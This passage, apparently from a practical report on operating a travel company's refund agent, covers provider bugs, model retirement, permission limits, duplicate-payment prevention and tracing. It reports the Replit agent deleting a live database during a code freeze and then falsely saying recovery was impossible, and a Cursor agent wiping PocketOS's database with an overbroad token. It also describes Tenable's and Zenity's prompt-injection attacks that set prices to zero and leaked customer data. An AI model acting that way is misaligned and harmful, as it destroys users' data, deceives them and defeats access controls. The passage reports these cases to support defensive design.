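For most refunds the variation is harmless. It matters in borderline cases, where the token that varies might determine whether the agent calls the refund tool or the tool that asks for more documents. Removing the variation would make the agent's decisions repeatable but no more accurate.

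### The Claude bugs of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a provider unintentionally making its models worse. Three bugs overlapped in the systems that run Claude. The model's weights stayed the same, so a client checking its name and version would have found nothing wrong.

On August 5, Anthropic began misrouting some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on August 31. The routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one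 message misrouted.

A faulty setting introduced on August 25 made some servers assign high probabilities to tokens that rarely belong in the text. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious errors. The bug affected two Opus models for up to four days and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The last bug appeared when Anthropic tried to fix an older problem. The company spreads the calculation of probabilities over many chips, and some operations ran at a different precision from others. They could give different answers for which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out altogether. Engineers had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. On August 26, they replaced the workaround with what they believed was a proper fix. This exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most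 probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same request could work once and fail the next time. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its standard tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

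Customers learned the causes late. Anthropic announced on September 12, in the status page post *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified them, and it published the full account on September 17, 43 days after the first bug appeared. The effects varied with where a client bought its access. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Bedrock customers also had to wait until September 18 for the complete fix.

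If the refund agent had run on Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's own API, about 80 of its 10,000 monthly cases would have gone to the wrong servers at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, assuming each conversation stayed on one server. Most of those cases would probably still have ended correctly. The company would have seen a few odd refunds and had no reason to suspect the model.

### Quality problems in 2026

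Anthropic had promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems, but in spring 2026 users again complained for weeks before the company found the causes, this time in the software around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes degraded Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a kit that builders use to make their own agents. The API was unaffected, so the changes could have affected clients whose builders used the SDK but not those whose builders wrote their own scaffold.

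One change, on March 4, reduced how long Claude Code let the model reason by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. A second was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it again at every later turn, so the model became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed several code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause. The third change instructed the model to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.

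Companies that build AI agents for other organisations have such problems too. In January 2026 one of them, Amigo AI, found garbled text in about 0.1% of messages in one region (Pingoru, 2026). It blamed a hardware fault combined with a change it had made to the characters in its instructions. It expected to confirm a fix within about half an hour, but ended up moving the affected instructions to another model, GPT 5.1, and declared the problem solved on January 28. Unlike the travel company, Amigo AI still had engineers who could make the switch.

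### When the provider retires the model

Retirement is the only change by the provider that is certain to happen. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to a retired model fail with an error. The consultancy needed ten weeks to build the refund agent, which is longer than the minimum notice.

A model can be withdrawn little more than a year after its release. Ten of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 reported using Claude models such as Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, or OpenAI's o3. Sonnet 4 stopped working on June 15, 2026, about 13 months after its release. Make, a service for automating office work, told its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still calling the model would fail from that day. According to the IT firm Private DevOps,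 the date-stamped version of o3 and several versions of GPT-5 end in December 2026.

A newer model is usually more capable, but it may not suit the old scaffold. Pan and colleagues found that instructions, checks and tests become fitted to the behaviour of one model, so an upgrade can break a working agent. Some teams therefore keep an old model running alongside the new one, which they can do only until its provider switches it off. The paper cites only one interviewed team for this practice, so it is unclear how common it is. The researchers also heard that models with extra training for one client are especially fragile, because the builder has to pay for that training again when the underlying model changes.

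Providers also retire whole interfaces. OpenAI closed its Assistants API on August 26, 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. Its *Deprecations* page lists November 30 as the scheduled shutdown date for Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents. Changing a model's name may take one line in the scaffold's settings, but a programmer has to rewrite part of the scaffold to replace an interface.

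### How a client can notice a change

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, by Pan and colleagues, treats evidence of reliability as expiring when the model, its documents or its tools change, so the client then has to test again. This advice is sound, but clients can follow it only if they know something has changed.

Pinning guards against the most obvious problem, an unexpected change of model. The scaffold requests one dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of a general name that the provider can point to a newer model. The provider then can't replace the model without breaking its promise to keep that version fixed. Pinning would not have helped in August 2025, when the servers changed while the version stayed the same.

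Before a planned change of model, a client can run a regression test, a fixed set of cases whose correct outcomes it knows. Suppose the travel company has 300 past refund cases, of which the old model solves 270 and the new one 279. The new model could have gained those nine by solving 18 cases that the old one got wrong and failing 9 that it got right. If all nine failures involve partly used return tickets, the upgrade has created a new weakness that the total doesn't show. Someone has to read every case in which the two models' results differ. Each case should run several times on both models, so that random variation isn't mistaken for a difference between them.

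Probe prompts are a way to detect unplanned changes in the model. Every day the scaffold sends the model the same invented cases and compares the results with the known answers. It should compare the decision and the amount, not the wording, since requiring an exact match would cause constant false alarms.

Probes catch a large change quickly but easily miss a small one. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, a client would have to send about 370 independent probes for a 95% chance that at least one reached a wrong server. Sticky routing makes this worse, because probes sent in one conversation may all reach the same healthy server. Even a misrouted probe will often get the right answer. If 16% of requests are misrouted and the success rate for those requests drops from 90% to 80%, the overall rate falls only to 88.4%. The client would need about 5,900 graded cases from before the change and as many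 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level. At 50 probes a day, each set would take almost four months.

Statistical tests can get more out of each answer by comparing the full text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed the approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the API, several times each, and measures how similar the answers are:

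difference = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the API's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both groups of answers come from the same model, answers are about as similar across the groups as within them, and the difference is close to zero. To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the difference. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, this suggests that the API is serving something else. The researchers tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights.

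The travel company has no copy of its closed model to use as a reference, but it can save a few thousand answers on the day it accepts the agent and compare later answers with those. The test can detect a change since that day, but it can't show that the provider was serving the right model in the first place. A weekly test at the 5% level will raise two or three false alarms a year.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song studied how to detect providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. Even with a reference for comparison, tests that used only the text of the answers struggled when the substitute was a compressed version of the same model, or when the provider used it for only some requests. Token probabilities reveal more, but many providers don't share them.

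A statistical alarm also does not show whether refunds have become worse. The model might have started to write "reimbursement" instead of "refund". The statistical test can also miss a change that affects only part-used tickets if none of the prompts concerns them. In practice, an alarm is a signal for the company to run its regression test again.

### After the builder has left

All of these defences need someone to operate them, and unless the handover named a successor to the consultancy, nobody does.

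The notice that a model is being retired may not reach the client. Anthropic emails customers that are actively using a model it is retiring on its API. If the consultancy opened the account, the email goes to the consultancy, possibly to an engineer who now works elsewhere. Clients that use Claude through a cloud platform have to check the dates themselves. OpenAI also notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation, and Microsoft's Azure cloud retires OpenAI's models on a separate schedule, as Private DevOps points out.

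Even a notice that reaches the client may not help if it is written for programmers. OpenAI's email about the end of the Assistants API recommended moving to another interface. In *Deprecation Notice*, a post on the help forum of the software company Zoho, a user copied out the email and asked what it meant for people using the integration and what they should do. The travel company should hold the provider account in its own name, have notices sent to a shared mailbox that two people read, and know which model the agent calls.

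Who owns the regression tests matters just as much. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 75% had no fixed set of test cases with expected results and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. A client that inherits such an agent has no tests to run when the model changes. If the consultancy did write tests, it may have kept them, or stored them in a form that works only with its own software. The travel company's refund staff can write the cases themselves, and 300 cases at ten minutes each would take 50 hours.

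Once the travel company has those cases, moving to a new model takes modest work. Running all 300 cases five times takes about 4,500 model calls, or 15% of a normal month's traffic. If 27 results differ and each takes ten minutes to review, a member of the refund team can review them in half a day. A programmer must then adjust the instructions and run the cases again, perhaps several times. Anthropic knows its models better than any client does and still spends time before each release adapting Claude Code to the new model, so the travel company should expect to do some of this work too.

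Someone has to pay for this work about once a year, and a fixed price for building an agent doesn't normally include it. The company could keep the consultancy on a retainer, hire another firm or train one of its own programmers, but the last two options require access to the scaffold's source code. If it does none of these, it may not find out that a model has been retired until the agent starts returning errors. It will then have to choose a new model that day and release it to customers without testing it.

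## Limiting what a failing agent can do

The travel company can limit the damage from the model's mistakes, even though it can't stop the model from making them or the provider from changing the model. If the refund tool never pays more than the ticket price, the agent can't refund €24,000 for the Lisbon flight, whatever the model writes.

Ordinary code outside the model has to enforce limits on what an agent can do. An instruction such as "never refund more than the price paid" is only part of the text that the scaffold sends to the model, so it makes an excessive refund less likely but doesn't stop the model from requesting one. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan and colleagues advise builders to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted service account (a login used by a program). In their view, written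 rules have to become permissions and checks that the agent can't waive.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. On July 17 he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

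Lemkin had not realised that the app kept its live and test data in a single database, and the agent could write to it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. On July 18 he reported that the agent had deleted the whole database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that when he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty.

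The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback included database changes. Lemkin tried one and had his data back by July 19. The agent's story about panicking is no more trustworthy than its claim about the rollback, because the model generated both in the same way.

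Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that Replit also began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which Masad told users would prevent such deletions "categorically".

That separation would have stopped the deletion, because an agent whose login opens only the development database can't delete live data, however badly it misreads a request. The written warnings could not block the agent. When Lemkin tried to freeze the code again on July 20, the agent broke the freeze seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce one.

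Replit now states in its documentation that the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. But the agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it deletes a column in the development database, publishing the app also deletes that column from the live one, though the software first flags the change and waits for the user's approval.

A similar deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to its cloud host, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later recovered the data.

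The agent had found an access token, a password for programs, on the user's computer that gave it access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admitted on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that its website made the broadest one the easiest to create. People who deleted data on the website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions by programs took effect immediately. In *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Railway announced the same 48-hour period for programs. PocketOS's founder blamed the token and the missing confirmation step more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

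Both were coding agents, which need much wider access than a refund agent does. The travel company can therefore set tighter limits than either firm could have.

### One refund, layer by layer

Suppose the customer with the cancelled Lisbon flight writes again, and this time the consultancy has built every layer of protection.

The scaffold checks the customer's identity by sending a code to the email address on the booking. It then stores the identity and attaches it to every tool call. Since the model never supplies the identity, a customer can't access someone else's booking by typing that person's name.

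The scaffold's login for the booking database can read bookings, and its login for the payment system can create refunds. Neither can change a price, delete a record or display a full card number. This is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its job requires. It matters for reading data as well as writing it, because 69% of the deployed agents surveyed in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al.) retrieved confidential data.

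The refund tool accepts only a booking reference and one of five reasons. When the customer is owed a full refund, the code can look up the €240 in the database, so the tool doesn't need a field for the amount and the model can't get the number wrong. For a partly used ticket, the model may still have to propose an amount.

A policy check in code confirms that the airline cancelled the flight, that the customer applied in time and that the company hasn't already refunded the booking. A simple comparison can't establish whether a family emergency counts as "exceptional hardship", so the model or a person has to decide cases like this.

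Amount limits apply to each refund and to the total paid over a period. Suppose the code passes any refund above €500 to a person and stops all payments once they reach €10,000 in an hour. If every case ends in a refund of €240, the agent normally pays about €3,300 an hour, so the hourly limit leaves room for busy periods. But 2,000 valid claims arriving at once after a storm would total €480,000, and a manager would have to raise the limit quickly.

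The approved refund then waits before the money is sent. With a hold of 24 hours, about 330 refunds worth a total of €80,000 are in the queue at any time. If the staff discover at noon that the agent has been misreading a new policy since the morning, they can cancel the affected payments. The hold achieves nothing if nobody looks at the queue, and it annoys customers who are owed the money.

Reversal is the weakest layer for a refund, because the company may have to ask the customer to return the money. It works better for the booking, which staff can restore if the agent marks it as cancelled instead of deleting the record. Abdelwahab's advice to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast" applies to both.

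### Text that the model mistakes for instructions

Customers can also attack the agent. In a prompt injection, someone puts text into a message or document, and the model follows that text as an instruction. This is possible because the scaffold sends the company's rules and the customer's words to the model as one long text, with no dependable barrier between them.

The security firm Tenable attacked a travel-booking agent it had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and filled with invented customers. The agent had strict written rules to verify customers' identities, according to Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data*. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how the researchers first got the agent to list all its tools by presenting the request as "agent instructions", then used another injection to have it change the price of a trip from $1,000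 to $0. The agent needed permission to edit bookings so that customers could change their dates, and that permission also covered the price.

Tenable's researchers obtained other customers' card details simply by asking the agent for bookings 23 to 25. Tenable had chosen a lookup tool that returns one booking at a time, expecting this to limit what a customer could see, but the agent called the tool once for each booking. A scaffold that attached the customer's verified identity to each lookup would have refused all three requests.

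Tenable sells security products and designed the vulnerable agent itself, so the test can't show how common such vulnerabilities are. Zenity, another security firm, used a more realistic design in a second demonstration, copying a customer-service agent that McKinsey had built and emailing it a prompt injection. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that the agent replied with customer data. Microsoft has since blocked that particular attack. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reported that Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury considers the weakness inherent in agents.

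If he is right, a builder should assume that any customer can make the agent call any of its tools with any arguments. The permissions are narrow enough if the company could accept the result. In the Lisbon case, an attacker with complete control of the model could get a refund only on their own ticket, and only if the airline had cancelled the flight.

### The refund that pays twice

A refund can also go wrong when the model makes no mistake. Suppose the scaffold requests a €240 refund by bank transfer and waits ten seconds for confirmation. The payment system sends the money, but the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. The scaffold records a timeout and tries again, so the customer receives €480.

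If the company loses 0.5% of its confirmations, this happens 50 times a month and costs €12,000. Card refunds are often safer, because a payment system can block refunds totalling more than the customer paid. Transfers, vouchers and goodwill payments lack that protection.

The scaffold can't give up after a timeout, because the payment may never have happened. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. The scaffold creates a key for the Lisbon refund and sends it with every attempt. The payment system carries out the first request it receives with that key and answers any repeat with the saved result. This makes the refund idempotent, meaning that repeating the request has no further effect.

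Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the keys work at a large payment company. Stripe rejects a repeated key if the other details of the request have changed, so a second request for €420 under the same key produces an error. It also saves failures, so a retry after a server error may return the same error. It may delete a key after 24 hours and then treat a request with that key as new. A scaffold that retries a refund two days later could therefore pay twice, even with the same key, so the travel company should also keep its own record of which bookings it has refunded.

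Without keys, an agent can check whether the payment went through before it tries again. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) put this check into software around the tool in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. After an unclear response, the software waits and looks up the result, which can be "done", "not done" or "unknown". It repeats the action only if the result is "not done", and it sends a key where the tool accepts one. The check has to cover the amount and status as well as whether a record exists, because a half-finished refund may already have a record.

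The method reduced duplicate actions in simulated tests with one small Google model. However, the tests probably exaggerate the benefit over a sensibly instructed agent, because the researchers told the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran a much larger experiment, with nine models and 25,930 simulated tasks such as billing customers and sending emails. Each task required every action to happen exactly once. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate action for four of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. In the first two columns of results, only some of the tools accepted keys.

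| What happened to the request | Agent alone | Scaffold checks before retrying | Agent alone, all tools accept keys | Scaffold checks and attaches keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action done, confirmation lost | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Action done, server reported an error | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Action still in progress, done 90 seconds later | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

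When an action succeeds but its confirmation is lost, stronger models are less likely to repeat the action. The six strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had gone through before retrying, while two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But checking fails if the first request is still in transit, because the agent finds no payment, for example, and sends another. In that case, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

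Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose an agent always completes a missing refund within ten minutes. If the first request never arrived, the agent must send another within that time. If the first request is stuck and goes through after eleven minutes, the agent can't tell the difference within those ten minutes, so it also sends another and the customer is paid twice.

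Waiting works when the delay is short and known. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking completed only 84% of tasks without a duplicate. When the scaffold attached keys, agents completed 94% without a duplicate, and the average task took a minute and a half.

Most of the duplicates that still occurred when keys were in use came from agents that had sent no key with their first attempt. A few came from agents that had generated a new key for the retry. The scaffold should therefore create the key itself, save it before the first attempt, and ignore any key the model generates.

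These percentages apply only after a fault occurs, and Li's simulation can't measure how often real payment systems lose a confirmation. The company can ask its payment provider whether refunds accept keys, and a programmer can check the answer by making a payment in a test account and then cutting the connection.

### Keeping a long run under control

Besides timeouts and keys, builders have several older techniques for runs with many steps. One is to wait longer before each retry, which also helps with rate limits. The delay usually doubles each time, so four retries after 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds add up to 15 seconds of waiting. Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, recommends adding a random amount to each delay so that chats that failed together don't all retry at once.

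Retries can multiply without anyone noticing. If the scaffold makes up to four attempts and the payment company's software library tries each one four times, the payment system may receive 16 requests for one refund. This is dangerous unless the requests share a key. In Li's experiment, automatic retries that the agent couldn't see cut the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says its libraries can generate keys along with the retries, but the builder has to make sure a retry by the scaffold reuses the same key.

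A circuit breaker stops the retries when a service is clearly down. After, say, five failures in a row, the scaffold stops sending refunds for a minute, then tries one. If that one succeeds, the scaffold resumes normal service. The company can also use a circuit breaker on its own agent, for example by halting all refunds when the policy check rejects 20 in an hour.

The scaffold protects against interrupted runs by saving each finished step to a database. If its server crashes after the Lisbon refund, the restarted run skips the payment and only has to message the customer. A scaffold that keeps its progress only in memory would start from the beginning and pay the refund again.

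### Releasing an agent in stages

Tests can't cover everything customers will write, so a careful builder widens the agent's access to real cases gradually. The builder first replays past cases, with the scaffold substituting a dummy for the payment tool, and compares the agent's decisions with those of the staff. Replay is cheap and safe, but it tests decisions better than conversations because a customer from last year can't answer a new question from the agent.

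Next, the agent runs in parallel with the staff. It reads live messages and makes decisions, but only the staff's decisions take effect. Two weeks of this cover about 4,700 cases. If the agent and the staff disagree on 10% of them and each disagreement takes ten minutes to read, the review takes about 78 hours. Some disagreements will be staff errors. Since no money moves, this stage doesn't reveal lost confirmations, so the builder has to inject such faults in a test environment.

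The agent then takes over a small share of real cases. With 1% of the traffic, it handles 100 cases a month. If it makes a serious error in 1% of cases, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 contain none. The chance that the first 500 contain none is below 1%. The company should therefore decide when to expand based on the number of cases handled, since a week without serious errors is weak evidence. It can also expand by type of case, starting with cancelled flights and leaving partly used tickets to the staff.

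A new model or a rewritten instruction should go through the same stages. The scaffold also needs a switch that sends all new cases back to the staff if something goes wrong, and somebody at the travel company has to know where it is.

### What a ten-week build leaves out

Evidence comparing short projects with long ones is lacking, so we can only infer what a ten-week build tends to skip. The interviews for *Measuring Agents in Production* give the best indication. Teams in regulated fields needed expert-made test sets, and collecting and labelling the data took months, longer than the consultancy's whole contract. Four of the five teams that built their own test sets saved effort by reusing logs, support tickets and existing test cases, which a travel company also has.

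The interviewed builders also prioritized output quality over security, and relied on restricted designs such as read-only access to keep their agents safe. This is reasonable for an agent that only reads, but a refund agent needs write access, so someone must deliberately narrow its permissions. The two database deletions suggest that this step is easy to miss, since the easiest setup at both Replit and Railway gave the agent too much access.

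Security vendors offer more dramatic numbers. Zenity warned that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were vulnerable to injections like the one it had demonstrated. But Zenity sells protection for agents, and its count doesn't measure how many of those agents attackers have exploited or what the attacks cost.

For the travel company, the parallel run is probably the most tempting part to cut. It takes up two weeks, a fifth of the build, staff still do all the work, and the client gets no new feature from it. Fault tests are also easy to drop, because faults such as lost confirmations don't occur in a demonstration. Giving each refund a unique key to prevent double payments may take a programmer a day or two. On the assumptions above, those payments would cost €12,000 a month. The client can write the parallel run and the fault tests into the acceptance conditions before the consultancy starts.

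### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

A reader might object that an agent surrounded by this many checks is hardly an agent, and that if code determines the amount, the eligible bookings and the order of steps, the company might as well have built an online form.

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed accepted this trade. Sixteen of the 20 gave their agents a predefined sequence of tasks, and only one let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox (an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm) with automatic checks on the results. One team's agent investigated outages in read-only mode and wrote bug reports for engineers. Some teams let agents make changes only in a sandbox and applied those changes to live systems after rule-based checks. Others put a wrapper interface between the agent and the real system, so that the agent could request only a few simple operations.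 Still others gave the agent the same permissions as the employee using it.

These interviews show that builders found restricted agents worth having. The model in a restricted agent still does what a form can't, such as working out from an angry, rambling message which booking the customer means and what they want. But the interviews don't prove that the restrictions made the agents succeed, because the researchers spoke only to teams whose agents had reached production or pilot use.

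The objection is stronger against some limits than others. Keys, identity checks and narrow logins take nothing away from an honest customer with a valid claim. Amount limits and holds do have a drawback, but the company can calculate its size. If 90% of 10,000 monthly refunds are below €500 and a person spends three minutes on each of the rest, the reviews take 50 hours a month, compared with 500 hours if people approved every refund.

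Better models justify loosening some of these limits, but not all. A model that reads the policy more accurately can handle harder cases, but it still lacks information about whether a missing payment is about to go through. The company can start with a low limit on refund amounts and raise it as the evidence grows. If staff check 3,000 refunds and find no serious errors, the company can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 0.1%, at least for refunds of the same kind and size.

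## Recording what the agent did and reconstructing a failure

Refund limits cap the cost of a mistake, but when a customer complains, someone at the travel company still has to find out what the agent read, what it decided and what the scaffold then did. They need a trace, the time-ordered record of one agent run. A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a model call or a payment, with its start and end times, inputs and result. A span also includes the identifier of the span that started it, so a programmer can see which model call led to which payment.

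### One wrong refund, span by span

Suppose a customer flew to Lisbon and the airline then cancelled the flight home. They had paid €240, of which €90 was for the outward flight and €150 for the return. Until August 31 the company refunded half the fare in such cases, but since September 1 it has refunded the price of the cancelled flight. This customer should get €150, but on October 14 the agent pays €120.

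| Span | Time | Operation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Customer message | Return flight cancelled, asks for a refund |
| 2 | 10:02:12 | Model call | Requests a booking lookup |
| 3 | 10:02:15 | Booking lookup | €240 paid; outward flight €90, flown; return flight €150, cancelled by the airline |
| 4 | 10:02:16 | Policy search by the scaffold | Refund policy version 7, valid until August 31: refund half the fare |
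| 5 | 10:02:17 | Model call | Requests a refund of €120 |
| 6 | 10:02:21 | Rule check | Amount below €240, flight cancelled, no earlier refund: passed |
| 7 | 10:02:21 | Refund tool | €120 paid |
| 8 | 10:02:23 | Model call | Tells the customer that €120 is the full amount due |

The error is in span 4, where the search returned a document that had expired six weeks earlier. The wrong amount first appears in span 5, so a hurried reader would blame the model, but the model correctly applied the policy it received. A model that checked dates might have caught this, but the company should repair the search.

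*TRACE* (2026), a study of how to link agent failures to the documents behind them, uses a very similar fault as a test case. An outdated instruction file sets the payment limit at $50,000, but the current policy sets it at $25,000. A $45,000 invoice therefore skips the procurement department, and two later steps ignore data showing that it needed a review.

Nobody could find the error in the Lisbon trace if span 4 recorded only that the search had succeeded. The table lists what a trace needs to record so that someone can explain a wrong refund.

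| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | Whether the version changed |
| Full instructions and their version | Whether someone edited a rule before the failure |
| Retrieved documents, with text and version | Whether the model had the right policy |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Whether the agent asked for the wrong thing or the tool did the wrong thing |
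| Rule checks, including those the case passed | Which safeguards ran and what they compared |
| Approver, and what they had on screen | Whether a person had the facts to catch the mistake |
| Time of each span | Timeouts, retries and the order of events |
| Tokens and cost | Loops and repeated calls |

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the inputs matter. They collected complete traces of 220 failures from three agent systems and asked language models to find the step at which each failure became inevitable. A model that read the whole trace at once found the exact step in 28% of cases. Without the inputs and the general information about the system, it found the step in 16%.

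A small program between the agent and the model API collected the traces by copying every request and response. It required no changes to the agent, so a client that can redirect the agent's traffic could add such a program even if it can't read the builder's code.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If a builder invents its own names for these fields, the next programmer has to work out what they mean. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is developing common names for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* records a run of an agent as an "invoke_agent" span and a tool call as an "execute_tool" span. The agent span must give the type of operation and the provider. It should also give the agent's version and an identifier for the conversation if the software has them. The conventions recommend separate fields for the model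 requested and the model that produced the response, which helps when the builder hasn't pinned a model version.

Recording the instructions and messages is optional and off by default, which is sensible because they often contain personal data. But a builder can follow the conventions and still deliver traces that don't contain the text of the refund policy.

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested how well five language models could find the faulty step in an agent's run from full and sparse traces. They generated 216 faulty runs, in which a wrong reference planted at an early step made a later step update the wrong record, and mixed them with 96 sound runs. With full traces, the models found the faulty step in 34% to 97% of cases. With only the fields that Zhu and Pu classed as compatible with OpenTelemetry, the models still recognised nearly every failed run but found the faulty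 step at most 0.5% of the time. OpenTelemetry can carry much more than those fields, so the result is a reason to avoid minimal settings rather than the standard itself.

The conventions are also unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that on August 21 they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Field names may therefore change, so the builder should record which version it used. Adopting the conventions also takes continuing work. OpenTelemetry (2026) said in November that a programmer has to find suitable places in an agent framework to attach the recording, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes.

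Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway, a service that passes requests on to models and records them. He concedes that a gateway records only the traffic that goes through it. In the Lisbon case, it would record the three model calls and, with text capture switched on, the outdated policy, because the scaffold sent that to the model. It would not record the rule check, which ran inside the scaffold.

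### Reasoning and replay

Many models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Some providers return only a summary of it, or nothing, so the trace contains the request for €120 but not the steps that led to it. Wang points out that OpenTelemetry's fields can't supply the missing steps, because software can record only what it receives.

Even the complete reasoning text may misstate how the model reached its answer. Pan and colleagues note in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that this can happen even when the answer is correct. For example, the model could write that €120 was a fair compromise when it had halved the fare as the old policy required. An explanation the agent gives afterwards is even weaker evidence, as the Replit agent's false claim about the rollback showed.

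Using a different model as the investigator doesn't remove the problem. Zhu and Pu also built pairs of traces that looked identical but had different causes, so the only correct response was to name no single cause. Instructing the models to check first whether the evidence supported a single cause reduced unfounded answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points in three models, but the other two still named a cause every time.

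*Agentic AI contracts*, by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, advises clients to make suppliers keep logs of an agent's "actions and reasoning steps" that can explain its decisions. A supplier can promise to keep the reasoning text it receives, but not that the text is the true explanation, so the client should insist more firmly on records of the documents, tool results and rule checks.

An investigator would also want to rerun the failed case, but an exact replay is usually impossible. Rounding varies with the load on the provider's servers, the provider may have retired the model, and the booking database has changed since. Some model APIs accept a seed, a number that controls random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

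A programmer can repeat the failed case many times under controlled conditions. The scaffold sends the saved inputs to the same model version and returns the saved tool results instead of calling the tools, so no money moves. If 19 of 20 runs give €120 with policy version 7, and 19 of 20 give €150 with version 8, the policy document almost certainly caused the error. Rare errors are much harder to reproduce. An error that occurs in 2% of runs has a one-in-three chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, and the programmer needs about 150 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

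In experiments by Chen and colleagues, an agent that investigated the saved traces found the exact step of the failure in 30.3% of cases. An agent that could also re-run the system from a suspected step did only slightly better, finding it in 33.3%.

### How well people and models find the faulty step

An eight-span trace takes a few minutes to read, but other agents take more than a hundred steps. Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate the search for the step that caused a failure, which they call failure attribution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

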